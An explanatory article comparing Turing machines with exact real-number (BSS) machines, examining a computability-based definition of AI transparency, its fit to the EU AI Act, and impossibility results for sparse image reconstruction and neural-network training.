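# Hypercomputation and guarantees for trustworthy AI: what exact real-number machines could prove, and whether they can be built

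## Computing with real numbers: Turing machines and exact machines

Some mathematicians argue that no digital computer, however fast, can provide certain guarantees for AI systems, such as that one program will solve every image-reconstruction problem of a given size to a stated accuracy. They also argue that a machine able to store real numbers exactly, to infinitely many digits, could provide some of these guarantees.

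In *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints*, Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2024) base the claim on a comparison of two mathematical models of a computer. The Turing machine represents digital hardware, and the Blum-Shub-Smale (BSS) machine represents an idealised analog device. The mathematical part of the claim depends on how the models differ in what they allow a computer to do with a real number. The physical part is separate. No real device corresponding to the BSS machine exists at present, as Boche, Fono and Kutyniok acknowledged in *Inverse Problems are Solvable on Real Number Signal Processing Hardware* (2022).

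### Turing machines and the halting problem

Alan Turing described his machine in 1936, before there were electronic computers. It has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that scans one cell at a time. At any moment the machine is in one of finitely many internal states. A fixed table lists, for each state and scanned symbol, which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Blum's *Computing over the Reals* gives an example with two states, A and B. In state A the machine prints 1, moves right and enters B; in state B it prints 0, moves right and enters A. It writes 101010 and continues this pattern endlessly.

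A Turing machine has unlimited tape and time, but it must reach each answer in finitely many steps. A proof that no Turing machine can compute something therefore also applies to any digital computer that engineers could build. Logicians proposed several other definitions of a mechanical procedure, and all of them yielded the same computable functions. That agreement is the main support for the Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could compute by following fixed rules. *Computing over the Reals* (Braverman and Cook, 2008) discusses a stronger version, which covers any function that a physical device can compute. A working exact machine that computed a function no Turing machine can would refute this version.

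Turing's 1936 paper also contains a problem that no Turing machine can solve. The halting problem is to determine, from the text of a program and its input, whether the program eventually stops. If some program H always did this correctly, a programmer could use it to write a second program, D. D takes the text of any program P and uses H to determine whether P halts when given its own text as input. If H outputs yes, D loops forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D is run on its own text, it either halts or runs forever. If it halts, H must have output yes, so D loops forever. If it never halts, H must have output no, so D stops. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

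We can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. The halting problem is therefore semidecidable, meaning that a machine can confirm every yes but may run forever when the answer is no. A problem is decidable if some machine always halts with the correct answer.

A hypercomputer is a hypothetical machine that computes a function no Turing machine can compute. The standard example is a machine that decides the halting problem. Many functions are beyond Turing machines, because every program is a finite text and all programs can be listed in order, but no list can contain every yes-or-no function of the whole numbers. In the late 1930s Turing studied machines equipped with an oracle, a source of answers that the machine consults without computing them. He used oracles as a mathematical tool and remarked that an oracle could not itself be a machine.

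### How a Turing machine handles a real number

At any moment a Turing machine has read or written only finitely many symbols, and most real numbers have no finite description. Turing called a number computable if a machine can write down its decimal expansion digit by digit. Constants such as π, e and the square root of 2 are computable. Since one can list the programs but not the real numbers, nearly all real numbers are uncomputable.

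Braverman and Cook construct one of the failures explicitly. They number all the polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients and define d as the sum of 4^-n over every n for which the nth equation has a solution in whole numbers. In base 4, the nth digit of d after the point is 1 if the nth equation is solvable and 0 if it is not. The digits after the nth contribute at most a third of 4^-n to d, so anyone who knows the earlier digits can work out the nth from a sufficiently good approximation of d. A program that approximated d to any accuracy could therefore decide which equations are solvable, and Yuri Matijasevich proved in 1970 that no program can.

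Decimal digits are an awkward way to give real numbers to a machine for calculation. Suppose a machine must triple a number whose digits begin 0.333. As long as only 3s arrive, it cannot print even the first digit of the result, because a later 2 would put the answer below 1, making that digit 0, while a later 4 would put the answer above 1. The modern theory avoids this problem by representing a real number x as a sequence of fractions, the kth of which lies within 2^-k of x. The machine can read any finite number of terms. A real function f is Turing-computable if some Turing machine, given any such sequence for x and a whole number n, halts with a fraction within 2^-n of f(x).

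For example, to compute e^x to within 2^-n for x between −1 and 1 and n at least 4, Braverman and Cook add the first n+1 terms of the series 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + ... The omitted terms total less than 2^-(n+1). The machine reads a fraction q within 2^-(n+4) of x and evaluates the sum at q. Using q instead of x changes the sum by less than 2^-(n+2), and rounding adds an error of less than 2^-(n+2), so the total error is less than 2^-n. Every step uses only fractions, and the required input accuracy is known before the machine reads q.

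Braverman and Cook let x be any real number, with an oracle supplying the fractions. Boche and colleagues instead restrict the Turing machine to computable numbers, so that some Turing machine could also generate the input. They note that an impossibility result for the restricted machine also applies to the machine with an oracle, but a result for the machine with an oracle does not necessarily apply to the restricted one.

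### Continuity and the test for zero

Every Turing-computable function is continuous, meaning that small enough changes in x produce only small changes in f(x). This is because the machine reads only finitely many fractions before it gives an answer. Suppose it is given a representation of x that is twice as accurate as required, and it computes f(x) within 2^-n without reading past the Kth fraction. If y is within 2^-(K+1) of x, those same K fractions also begin a valid representation of y. Given that representation, the machine goes through the same steps and prints the same answer. The answer is within 2^-n of both f(x) and f(y), so they differ by at most twice 2^-n. Since n was arbitrary, f is continuous at x.

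One of the simplest functions of a real number that a Turing machine cannot compute is the test for whether x equals 0, which has the value 1 at zero and 0 everywhere else. Suppose a machine is given the representation 0, 0, 0 and so on, and must give the answer within 1/4. A correct machine must halt after reading some number K of fractions and print something close to 1. But the number 2^-K also has a representation that begins with K zeros, so the machine prints the same answer for it, which is wrong. Reading more fractions before halting only moves the mistake to a smaller number. The test is therefore semidecidable in one direction only. A machine can confirm that x differs from 0, because it will eventually read a fraction that is further from 0 than that fraction's permitted error, but it can never confirm that x is 0.

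A Turing machine can tell whether a fraction written out in full is zero by checking its numerator. The test is difficult when the machine has only approximations of the number, even if the number is computable. For any program P, consider a number that equals 2^-t if P halts at step t, and equals 0 if P never halts. A Turing machine can approximate this number to within 2^-k, for any k, by running P for k steps and checking whether it has halted. But deciding whether the number is exactly 0 would mean deciding whether P ever halts.

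It is debatable how much the loss of discontinuous functions matters. Braverman and Cook consider the step function, which is 0 for negative x and 1 otherwise. They note that one could argue a physical device cannot compute it, since no fixed precision is enough near 0. But they also concede that the function does not look hard, and that a program can easily draw its graph, which is two half-lines.

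### The BSS machine

In 1989, Blum, Shub and Smale's *On a Theory of Computation and Complexity over the Real Numbers* proposed a model that avoids this difficulty. They wanted to study numerical algorithms. Newton's method, for instance, searches for a root of f by repeatedly replacing x with x − f(x)/f′(x). Mathematicians analyse it as an operation on real numbers and count each multiplication as one unit of work, whatever the size of the numbers. Blum later argued that the method loses its natural structure when it is translated into operations on bits.

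A memory cell of a BSS machine holds an entire real number. The program is a finite flow chart with five kinds of node:

- The input node places the given real numbers in memory.
- A computation node replaces the stored numbers with polynomials in them, or with ratios of polynomials. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division are the basic cases, and each is exact.
- A branch node compares a stored number with 0 and sends the computation one way if the number is negative and the other way if it is not. The comparison is exact too.
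- A node for reaching distant memory lets one finite program handle inputs of any length. The 1989 paper calls it simply a "fifth node" and has it copy a number from one address to another; in Blum's later account it shifts the machine's view of a tape by one cell.
- An output node delivers the result and stops the machine.

For example, the equation ax² + bx + c = 0, with a ≠ 0, has a real solution exactly when b² − 4ac ≥ 0. A BSS machine given the three coefficients can decide this by computing b² − 4ac and comparing it with 0. A Turing machine can do the same if a, b and c are fractions written out in full. If it has only representations of the coefficients, and b² − 4ac is 0, it can read forever without determining whether a solution exists.

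The BSS machine can also round a positive number down to a whole number by subtracting 1 while the number is at least 1 and counting the subtractions. This rounding function jumps at every whole number, so by the continuity theorem no Turing machine computes it on all positive real numbers. To this extent the BSS machine is a hypercomputer, assuming it starts with the exact value of the input in memory.

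An exact machine can also gain power from its program, which may contain finitely many real constants, including uncomputable ones. Blum and colleagues point out that, for any set of positive whole numbers, one such constant is enough to decide which numbers belong to it. For example, let the nth binary digit of s be 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it does not. A machine with s built in doubles it, compares the result with 1, subtracts 1 if the result is at least 1, and repeats. The nth comparison shows whether the nth program halts, but only because s already encodes the answer. *Computational Dynamical Systems* (2024) describes such features as pathological and, following a suggestion by Mark Braverman, allows only computable constants. When someone claims that an exact machine solves a problem, it is worth checking which constants its program contains. Even with arbitrary constants,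 exact machines have limits, such as being unable to decide their own halting problem.

### Why the exact machine cannot compute a square root

Exact arithmetic limits what a machine can compute, as a single run through the flow chart shows. Each computation node applies polynomials or ratios of polynomials to earlier results, so every result is a ratio of polynomials in the original input. Each branch taken amounts to a polynomial inequality that the input must satisfy. The inputs that follow one path therefore form a semialgebraic set, which is a set defined by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities, and a single ratio of polynomials gives the output on that set. Because there are finitely many paths of each length, Blum and colleagues conclude that the inputs on which a machine halts divide into countably many semialgebraic pieces, with one such formula on each.

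The square root does not fit this pattern. Suppose a BSS machine computed √x exactly for every positive x. Each semialgebraic piece of the number line consists of finitely many points and intervals. Countably many finite sets of points could not cover all the positive numbers, so at least one piece contains an interval. On that interval √x would equal p(x)/q(x) for some polynomials p and q, so p(x)² would equal x·q(x)². Two polynomials that agree on an interval are identical, but the highest power of x is even in p(x)² and odd in x·q(x)², so no such p and q exist. The exponential function fails as well, because no ratio of polynomials equals it on an interval. *Real-number Computability from the Perspective of Computer Assisted Proofs in Analysis* (2017) lists both as functions that are computable with some error but non-computable in the BSS model.

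A Turing machine can easily compute square roots. To find √x within 2^-n, the machine reads a fraction within 2^-(2n+2) of x, replacing it with 0 if it is negative. The square roots of two numbers differ by at most the square root of the numbers' difference, so the root of this fraction is within 2^-(n+1) of √x. The machine then uses Newton's method to find a fraction within 2^-(n+1) of that root. The method converges quickly. For the square root of 2, starting from 1, the successive values are 3/2, 17/12 and 577/408, and the last is already correct to about two parts in a million.

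So neither machine can compute everything the other can. The Turing machine can compute the square root and the exponential function, which the BSS machine cannot, but only the BSS machine can round down and test for zero. *On the Complexity of Real Functions* states a theorem that any set a BSS machine decides is a countable union of disjoint semialgebraic sets. The graph of e^x is not such a union, so the BSS machine also cannot decide which points lie on this curve, though any home computer can draw it. Braverman and Cook regard this as a weakness of the model for scientific computing, because its impossibility results do not match what programmers find possible in practice.

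This weakness depends on the requirement for exact output. A BSS machine can also run Newton's method and stop when the square of its current value is close enough to x. If the definition required only an answer within 2^-n, the BSS machine could compute everything a Turing machine can, by using exact comparisons to extract fractions close to x and then simulating the Turing machine step by step. Braverman and Cook mention relaxing the definition in this way, though they warn that a good general version is not straightforward to formulate. Under the relaxed definition, the exact machine is strictly more powerful than the Turing machine. Apart from anything a programmer hides in the constants, its whole advantage on real functions comes from exact comparisons of numbers it holds exactly.

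## How trustworthiness was defined as computability

The exact machine's advantage over the Turing machine is in computing functions of real numbers, and trustworthiness is not obviously a property of such functions. Boche and colleagues therefore defined transparency, one part of trustworthiness, as a mathematical condition on programs. They then proved that a machine can solve a problem transparently if and only if the problem is computable on that machine.

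### From legal demands to a definition

People who call an AI system trustworthy may mean that it is robust, fair, private, safe or easy to interpret, and no accepted formal definition exists. Boche and colleagues therefore start from three demands in the legal debate:

- Algorithmic transparency: legislators, operators, users and the people affected must be able to see the factors that determine an algorithm's decision.
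- Algorithmic accountability: it must be clear which person, organisation or possibly system answers for the harm that a decision causes, especially a faulty one.
- Right to explanation: a person affected by a decision may learn all the relevant factors and how each one applied in their case.

They formalise only transparency, which they call the backbone of the other demands. They reason that the right to explanation applies transparency to a single case, and that nobody can assign responsibility for a decision without understanding how the algorithm reached it. The point about responsibility is debatable, because the law can hold a dog's owner liable for a bite even if nobody understands why the dog bit.

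To define transparency mathematically, they describe a task as a function f from real numbers to real numbers. The inputs of f must include every factor that determines the correct outcome, so nothing else may influence the program's answer. They call an implementation transparent if running the algorithm on a particular machine does not change the function the algorithm is supposed to compute.

On a Turing machine, the representation of the input can be such an outside influence, because many different sequences of fractions represent the same x. Transparency on a Turing machine therefore means that any two representations of the same input lead to outputs that represent the same result. The result must also not depend on how the machine represents real constants in the program, such as a and b in a program for ax + b.

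For example, suppose a bank's program should approve a loan if a credit score is at least 1/2, and it decides by checking whether the tenth fraction in the score's representation is at least 1/2. If the representation of the score 1/2 repeats the fraction 1/2, the program approves the loan. If the kth fraction is instead 1/2 − 2^-k, the tenth is slightly below 1/2 and the program refuses the loan. The program is not transparent, because it makes different decisions for the same score.

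### The two theorems

The theorem for digital computers is that a Turing machine can run a transparent implementation of an algorithm that computes a function f if and only if f is Turing-computable.

Suppose first that f is Turing-computable, so some machine turns every representation of x into a representation of f(x). Any two representations of the same x then give representations of the same number, f(x), so the machine is transparent.

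For the converse, Boche and colleagues use a short lemma, which states that a program that is not transparent does not compute f. If two representations of x lead to different numbers, at least one of these numbers is not f(x). A program that computes f must therefore give f(x) for every representation of x, which makes f Turing-computable by definition. If f is not Turing-computable, every program fails on some representation of some input, where its output approaches either a wrong number or no number at all.

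The theorem for exact machines has the same form, with "BSS-computable" in place of "Turing-computable". A BSS machine holds x itself, so no second representation could lead to a different result, and any BSS machine that computes f is therefore transparent. Conversely, a transparent implementation that computes f on a BSS machine is a BSS machine that computes f.

Both proofs do little more than unpack definitions. Since every program that correctly computes f is transparent, one could delete the word "transparent" from either theorem without changing its content. The theorems are still useful to the authors because they turn any existing computability result, such as those on image reconstruction, into a result about transparency. But how to interpret these results depends entirely on whether correct computation is a good substitute for what people mean by transparency.

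### The pseudoinverse of a single number

The pseudoinverse, from linear algebra, shows how the two machines can differ. It extends division to cases where ordinary division is undefined. For a single number a, it equals 1/a if a is not 0, and 0 if a is 0.

This choice follows from the general definition, which requires the pseudoinverse p to satisfy a·p·a = a and p·a·p = p, and two symmetry conditions that always hold for single real numbers. If a is not 0, the equation a·p·a = a gives p = 1/a. If a is 0, the equation p·a·p = p gives p = 0. The pseudoinverse is used in least-squares fitting, where p·b is the value of x nearest to 0 among all those that bring ax as close as possible to b.

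A BSS machine can compute p with one comparison. It calculates −a² and checks whether the result is negative. If so, a is not 0 and the machine outputs 1/a. Otherwise it outputs 0.

A Turing machine cannot guarantee even a rough approximation of the pseudoinverse. As in the test for zero, a machine that reads K zeros and then answers must give the same answer for 2^-K, 2^-(K+1), 2^-(K+2) and so on. The pseudoinverses of these numbers, 2^K, 2^(K+1) and so on, grow without limit, so the machine's error has no upper bound, even though every input lies between 0 and 1.

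The machine cannot do better by inspecting the program that generates the fractions, because that would let it solve the halting problem. As before, let a be 2^-t if a program P halts at step t, and 0 if P never halts. Suppose a machine could always print a fraction within c of the pseudoinverse of a. Choose T so that 2^T is greater than 2c, and run P for T steps. If P has not halted by then, the pseudoinverse is more than 2c if P halts later and 0 if it never halts. The printed fraction is therefore more than c in the first case and at most c in the second, so comparing it with c would show whether P halts.

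*Turing meets Moore-Penrose* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2022) proves the general theorem that no Turing machine can approximate the pseudoinverse of matrices with at least two rows and two columns to within any finite error bound, even if the squares of the entries add up to at most 2. The proof uses a matrix with 1 and ε on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The diagonal of its pseudoinverse contains 1 and 1/ε when ε is positive, but 1 and 0 when ε is 0, which is the same problem that occurs with a single number.

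A standard iterative method for finding the pseudoinverse of a number a between −1 and 1 starts with x = a and repeatedly replaces x with 2x − ax². This converges to the right answer for every such a. If a is 2^-20, x roughly doubles at each step and takes about 40 steps to get near the answer, 2^20. If a is 0, x starts at 0, which is already correct, and stays there. When a program has only approximations of a, a value of x near 0 could mean that the calculation has finished or that it has barely started, so no stopping rule works for every input.

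The impossibility applies to a single program that must handle all inputs. For any particular computable number a, a correct program does exist, either one that prints 0 or one that calculates the reciprocal, but no program can always choose correctly between them. Boche and colleagues also show that extra information about the inputs can remove the difficulty. If an engineer knows that a is either 0 or has an absolute value greater than some fixed ε, the machine can read a fraction that differs from a by less than ε/2 and check whether the fraction's absolute value exceeds ε/2. But in general no program can check whether an input satisfies such a condition, so the engineer has to know this from another source.

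### How well the definition captures transparency

Philosophers usually relate transparency to what a person can know, whereas the mathematical definition does not mention a person. *Beyond transparency* (2025) gives a philosophical account in which a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if someone shows them how the algorithm arrived at it and they have reason to believe that it really did so.

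As a result, a system can satisfy the mathematical definition while remaining a black box. A trained neural network combines additions, multiplications and simple functions such as max(0, x). Boche and colleagues note that such a network is computable on a Turing machine, so by their theorem a digital computer can run a transparent implementation of the network's function, even if the network has billions of weights that nobody can interpret. Every network that a BSS machine can run is transparent on that machine, because each real number represents itself.

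A rule can also fail to meet the definition despite being easy to explain. One example is a rule that approves a loan when the score is at least 1/2. Its result jumps at 1/2, so no Turing machine computes it for all real scores, and it has no transparent implementation on a digital computer. A Turing machine can apply the rule if scores are whole numbers of points.

The paper describes a transparent implementation as a minimum requirement and says that a black box still needs further analysis. This accounts for the neural network, which meets the minimum but needs explaining, though not for the loan rule, which is easy to explain but fails it. The paper's definition is closer to a guarantee of correctness, meaning that the program delivers the right answer to any requested accuracy for every input. Such a guarantee could be valuable whether or not it counts as transparency.

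The framework also requires a known target function, f. Engineers often use deep learning precisely because nobody can write down f. For example, they have many pictures of pedestrians but no formula for recognising one. Boche and colleagues acknowledge that f may be unknown, or that people may not have identified all the factors that determine it. Image reconstruction is unusual because the engineer knows how the scanner turns an image into measurements. For this reason, Boche and colleagues warn in the journal version that their conclusions may not carry over to other settings, a warning missing from the limitations section of their January 2024 preprint. They still suspect that similar limits are common, since they arise even in such a well-behaved case. This is a reasonable conjecture, but each new task would need its own proof.

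Even when f is known, it may be the wrong function. If f treats one group of applicants unfairly, a transparent implementation reproduces the unfairness exactly. The framework also explicitly excludes running time, memory and energy, so a program that needed a billion years to answer would still qualify.

The authors acknowledge several of these limits. They write that their notion mainly guarantees a system's integrity, meaning that the system stays within its specified margin of operation. They doubt that it suits decisions made with incomplete information, where there may be no clear right answer. They also accept that people might adopt AI systems without any such guarantee. Self-driving cars, for instance, could become common because they reduce accidents on average, although the authors expect disputes over liability when accidents happen. They add that human judgement would probably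 not satisfy their criteria either.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is the paper's main example of a law that requires trustworthiness. The paper cites a high-level summary and European Commission web pages for the Act's content. The Act's articles are less demanding than the paper's definitions.

Article 13 requires the operation of high-risk AI systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Deployers are the people and organisations that use a system under their own authority. The word "sufficiently" makes transparency a matter of degree, and the article also requires that its type and degree be appropriate. *Recital 72* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) explains the rule on the grounds that some AI systems are opaque and complex, and deployers should be able to understand how they work.

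The provider must also supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 13*. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 13* page lists some of the contents, including the system's intended purpose, level of accuracy, limitations and potential risks. Requiring providers to state a level of accuracy allows for systems that sometimes make mistakes. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*.

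Article 86's right to explanation, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, entitles an affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The paper's version of this right covers all the relevant factors, whereas the Act requires only the main elements. The right also applies only when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A commentary from AlgoSoc argues that this narrow scope may limit the right's practical impact, and that an equivalent right in the EU's data protection law overshadows it.

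Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024), in *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act*, apply the framework to the Act. They use computability as a "surrogate" for potential legal demands and conclude that requirements such as transparency and the right to explanation may be impossible to satisfy on digital hardware in some settings. They also call their notion of trustworthiness "rather strict" and note that the result depends on how the task is described. For example, some impossibility results for classifiers disappear when the inputs are whole numbers.

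The wording of Articles 13 and 86 does not support this conclusion. If the ideal function f is not Turing-computable, no digital program can guarantee the right answer to any requested accuracy for every possible input, but neither article requires such a guarantee. A provider can still measure and report how often a system makes mistakes. A bank can still tell an applicant which factors mattered most in a refusal, because that explanation concerns one calculation that has already finished.

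## Image reconstruction on a digital computer

Boche and colleagues test their definition of transparency mainly on image reconstruction, where the target function has an exact mathematical form. A digital computer can run a transparent program for this task only if a Turing machine can compute that function. For two standard ways of reconstructing an image, no Turing machine can compute the function for every problem of a given size.

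### Recovering an image from too few measurements

An inverse problem is the task of recovering an object from indirect and noisy measurements of it. In the linear case, the measurements have the form

y = Ax + e

Here x is a list of N unknown numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and y is a list of m measurements. The matrix A describes how the scanner turns an image into measurements, and e is noise. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), A encodes a Fourier transform, so each measurement gives the strength of one wave pattern in the image. In computed tomography (CT), A encodes a Radon transform, so each measurement adds up the density along one line through the body. *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2022) studies the case where m is smaller than N, which is common because measurements require time, money and power.

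With fewer equations than unknowns, many different images fit the data. For example, the single equation x₁ + 2x₂ = 2 has infinitely many solutions. The pseudoinverse gives the one nearest to 0, which is (0.4, 0.8). Engineers often prefer a sparse solution, which has few nonzero entries, because most natural images can be written as a sum of suitable patterns, such as wavelets, with only a few large coefficients. One way to find a sparse solution is to minimise ‖x‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. In the example, this gives (0, 1), because x₂ is multiplied by 2 and so a smaller total satisfies the equation.

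Two standard optimisation problems use this idea:

- Basis pursuit: minimise ‖x‖₁ subject to ‖Ax − y‖₂ ≤ ε.
- Lasso: minimise λ‖x‖₁ + ‖Ax − y‖₂². A variant called the square-root lasso leaves out the square.

The notation ‖·‖₂ means Euclidean length. The number ε limits how far the solution may deviate from the measurements, and λ sets how heavily the lasso penalises a large ‖x‖₁. The objective is the quantity to minimise, and a minimiser is a solution that achieves the minimum.

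### An example with two unknowns

The difficulty for a Turing machine already appears in a lasso problem with one measurement, y = 1, and two unknowns:

minimise 0.2(|x₁| + |x₂|) + (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ − 1)²

Let a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 1 + δ, where δ is close to 0. The penalty is the same for both unknowns, but the one with the larger coefficient does more to bring a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ close to 1. Only that unknown is therefore nonzero in the minimiser.

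If δ is above 0, x₁ is 0 and the problem is to minimise 0.2x₂ + (a₂x₂ − 1)². Setting the derivative to zero gives x₂ = 1/a₂ − 0.1/a₂², which is close to 0.9. If δ is below 0, x₂ is 0 and the same calculation with a₁ = 1 gives x₁ = 0.9. If δ is exactly 0, every way of splitting 0.9 between the two unknowns is equally good. So the minimiser jumps from (0.9, 0) to about (0, 0.9) as δ rises through 0.

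Suppose a Turing machine reads a₂ as a sequence of fractions. As in the test for zero, a machine that answers after reading K fractions, all equal to 1, must give the same answer for a₂ = 1 + 2^-K and a₂ = 1 − 2^-K. The correct x₁ is 0 in one case and 0.9 in the other, so the machine's x₁ is off by at least 0.45 in at least one of them.

The machine could instead keep reading until it can determine whether a₂ is above or below 1. This works for every δ except 0. When δ is 0, the machine would read forever, even though any split of 0.9 would be correct. A machine that held both coefficients exactly could compare them in one step.

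### Minimisers and near-optimal answers

The two candidate answers are far apart but almost equally good. With δ = 0.001, the true minimiser has an objective value of about 0.18982, and the wrong candidate, (0.9, 0), has 0.19. The gap is roughly 0.18δ, so it vanishes as δ approaches 0. The compromise (0.45, 0.45) is also nearly optimal.

A Turing machine can compute the minimum value, but not the minimiser. In this example the minimum is 0.2/a − 0.01/a², where a is the larger of the two coefficients. The larger of two numbers is a continuous function of them, and a machine can compute it to any accuracy without determining which number is larger.

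A radiologist needs an image rather than the value of an objective, and *The Extended Smale's 9th Problem* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) gives this reason for studying minimisers. But in the two-variable example, the exact minimiser would not help the radiologist much either. The images (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the measurements 1 and 1 + δ, so if the noise is larger than δ, no method can tell which image produced the measurement. The exact minimiser still selects one of the two unknowns, but only because of a tiny difference between the coefficients, which gives no information about the patient.

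There is a condition on A that excludes such cases. Colbrook, in *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, a set of lecture slides, uses a version of the robust null space property. In its simplest form, it requires that for every vector x and every choice of s positions, the length of x at those positions is at most

ρ/√s · (sum of the absolute values of the other entries) + γ‖Ax‖₂

for fixed constants ρ < 1 and γ > 0. If Ax is close to 0, then x cannot have nearly all its weight in a few positions. As a result, two sufficiently sparse images that differ greatly cannot give nearly the same measurements.

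Under this condition, a near-optimal answer is also close to the true image. The distance between them is at most a constant times the sum of the noise, the true image's distance from being sparse, and the gap between the two images' objective values. A program can make this gap small, but the noise and the distance from sparsity limit every method that uses the same data, including one that finds the exact minimiser. Bastounis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about basis pursuit under this condition, since the limit on the accuracy of efficient algorithms is within a constant factor of the usual bound on recovery error.

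So a user whose scanner satisfies the condition loses little by accepting a near-optimal answer. The impossibility matters more to someone who needs every correct program to return the same image. A program that chose between x₁ and x₂ by checking whether the 30th fraction for a₂ is above 1 could give two very different results for the same input, as the bank's program could for credit scores. Both results would be nearly optimal, but the program would violate Boche and colleagues' definition of transparency.

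### The theorem for basis pursuit and lasso

The theorem of Boche and colleagues, published in *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory* in 2023, applies to every problem size with at least two unknowns and fewer measurements than unknowns. For basis pursuit with any fixed ε between 0 and 1/4, every Turing-computable function differs from the true solution by at least 1/4 on some input. For the square-root lasso with any fixed rational λ between 0 and 5/4, every such function has an error of at least 1/8 on some input. When a problem has several solutions, the theorem holds for any way of choosing among them.

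They prove this for Banach-Mazur computability, a weaker requirement than Turing-computability. A function is Banach-Mazur computable if it turns every computable sequence of inputs into a computable sequence of outputs. Every Turing-computable function is also Banach-Mazur computable, so a function that fails the weaker requirement is not Turing-computable.

The theorem concerns a single program that accepts any matrix A of the given size. Boche and colleagues point out in their work on exact machines that a program for one particular matrix may still exist. Such a program might be enough for a hospital with one scanner.

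The proof turns the jump in the solution into a test for the halting problem. It uses basis pursuit with y = 1 and two unknowns, and two sequences of matrices, (a + 2^-n, a) and (a, a + 2^-n) for n = 1, 2, 3, …, which both approach (a, a). As in the lasso example, only the unknown with the larger coefficient is nonzero in the solution, and here its value is (1 − ε)/(a + 2^-n). The solutions for one sequence therefore stay more than a fixed distance κ from those for the other.

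Any solution for the limit (a, a) must be more than κ/2 away from all the solutions for at least one of the sequences, because otherwise some solution for the first sequence would lie within κ of one for the second. Suppose a given solution for (a, a) is this far from all those for (a + 2^-n, a).

We can number all programs and assign a matrix to each. If the nth program halts at step q, its matrix is (a + 2^-q, a). If it never halts, its matrix is (a, a). A Turing machine can approximate this matrix to any accuracy without determining whether the program halts, as it could with the number that encoded a halting program in the test for zero.

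Suppose some computable function always came within κ/8 of the correct solution. If the nth program never halts, its matrix is the same as (a, a), so the function's values at the two matrices differ by less than κ/4. If the program halts, the correct solutions for the two matrices differ by more than κ/2. Each value is off by less than κ/8, so the values differ by more than κ/4. A machine could therefore decide whether the program halts by computing the difference accurately enough to tell whether it is above or below κ/4. No machine can decide this for every program, so no such function exists.

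Setting a close to 0 makes κ equal to 2 for every ε below 1/4, which gives the error of 1/4 in the theorem. The parameter ranges and error bounds come from this construction, and Boche and colleagues note that a more careful one would improve them.

### Why restricting the inputs does not help

The pseudoinverse was hard to approximate because its value could grow without limit. For basis pursuit and lasso, the theorem already restricts A and y to a bounded set. The jump occurs at a point inside that set, so excluding large inputs does not avoid it.

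Numerical analysts often guard against bad inputs by checking the condition number, which measures how strongly a small change in the input can affect the output. Boche and colleagues show that this check does not help either, by constructing a set of inputs on which all the relevant condition numbers are at most 1, yet every computable function is wrong by at least 1/10 on some input in the set. In this version λ lies between 0 and 1, and the range for ε is unchanged.

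A problem with a jump can have a condition number of 1 because the condition number does not measure the distance between the solutions on either side of the jump. In the two-variable example, the jump is at δ = 0, where every split of 0.9 is a solution, including (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9). There, the condition number measures the distance from this whole set to the solution for a nearby δ, which is small whether that δ is positive or negative. At any other δ, a sufficiently small change does not alter the sign of δ, so the solution moves only slightly.

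As with the pseudoinverse, no stopping rule for an iterative method can guarantee a given accuracy for every problem, even if the steps converge to a minimiser. Programmers rely on heuristics, which usually give acceptable results without guaranteeing that they are close to a minimiser.

### Networks that exist but that no algorithm can find

Engineers also train neural networks to turn measurements into images. No algorithm can train an accurate network for every A. A Turing machine can run a trained network to any accuracy, so such an algorithm would give a way to compute the reconstruction, which the theorem rules out.

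Colbrook, Antun and Hansen had already proved a more detailed result about training in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* (2021), whose journal version is *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (2022). They too consider networks meant to output solutions to basis pursuit and the two forms of the lasso. They first show that accurate networks always exist. In the two-variable example, one simple network outputs the solution for a positive δ and another outputs it for a negative δ. The training algorithm must choose between them using only approximations of a₂.

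They then show that the achievable accuracy can have sharp thresholds. For any whole number K of at least 3 and any number L of training data, there is a class of well-conditioned problems for which all of the following hold:

- No algorithm can train networks accurate to K digits for every problem in the class. An algorithm that uses random choices cannot do so with a probability above 1/2.
- Some algorithm achieves K − 1 digits, but every such algorithm needs arbitrarily many training data.
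- Some algorithm achieves K − 2 digits with only L training data.

A training set here contains finitely many measurement vectors, along with infinitely many ever closer approximations to those vectors and to A, as Colbrook's slides explain. Needing arbitrarily many training data therefore means needing ever closer approximations rather than scans of more patients.

The class of problems also depends on K. The two-variable example suggests how a barrier can occur at any digit. If both coefficients are close to 1,000 instead of 1, the minimiser has a size of about 0.001, and so does the jump. The best accuracy a machine can then achieve for x₁ in every case is about 0.0005. The theorem does not establish whether a particular scanner has such a barrier, or at which digit.

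Colbrook and colleagues illustrated the barrier by training networks of a standard design called LISTA on 8,000 samples. They used a 19 × 20 matrix based on the discrete cosine transform, which is similar to the Fourier transform. In the hardest class for K = 1, the networks' error was about 0.3 whether the inputs were accurate to 2^-10 or 2^-30. In the classes for K = 3 and K = 6, the errors were about 0.003 and 0.000003, and more accurate inputs did not reduce them either. These results match the theorem, although an experiment with particular networks cannot prove that all networks fail.

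According to *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, the impossibility holds even for a machine that can solve the halting problem, because the machine still receives only approximations of A and y.

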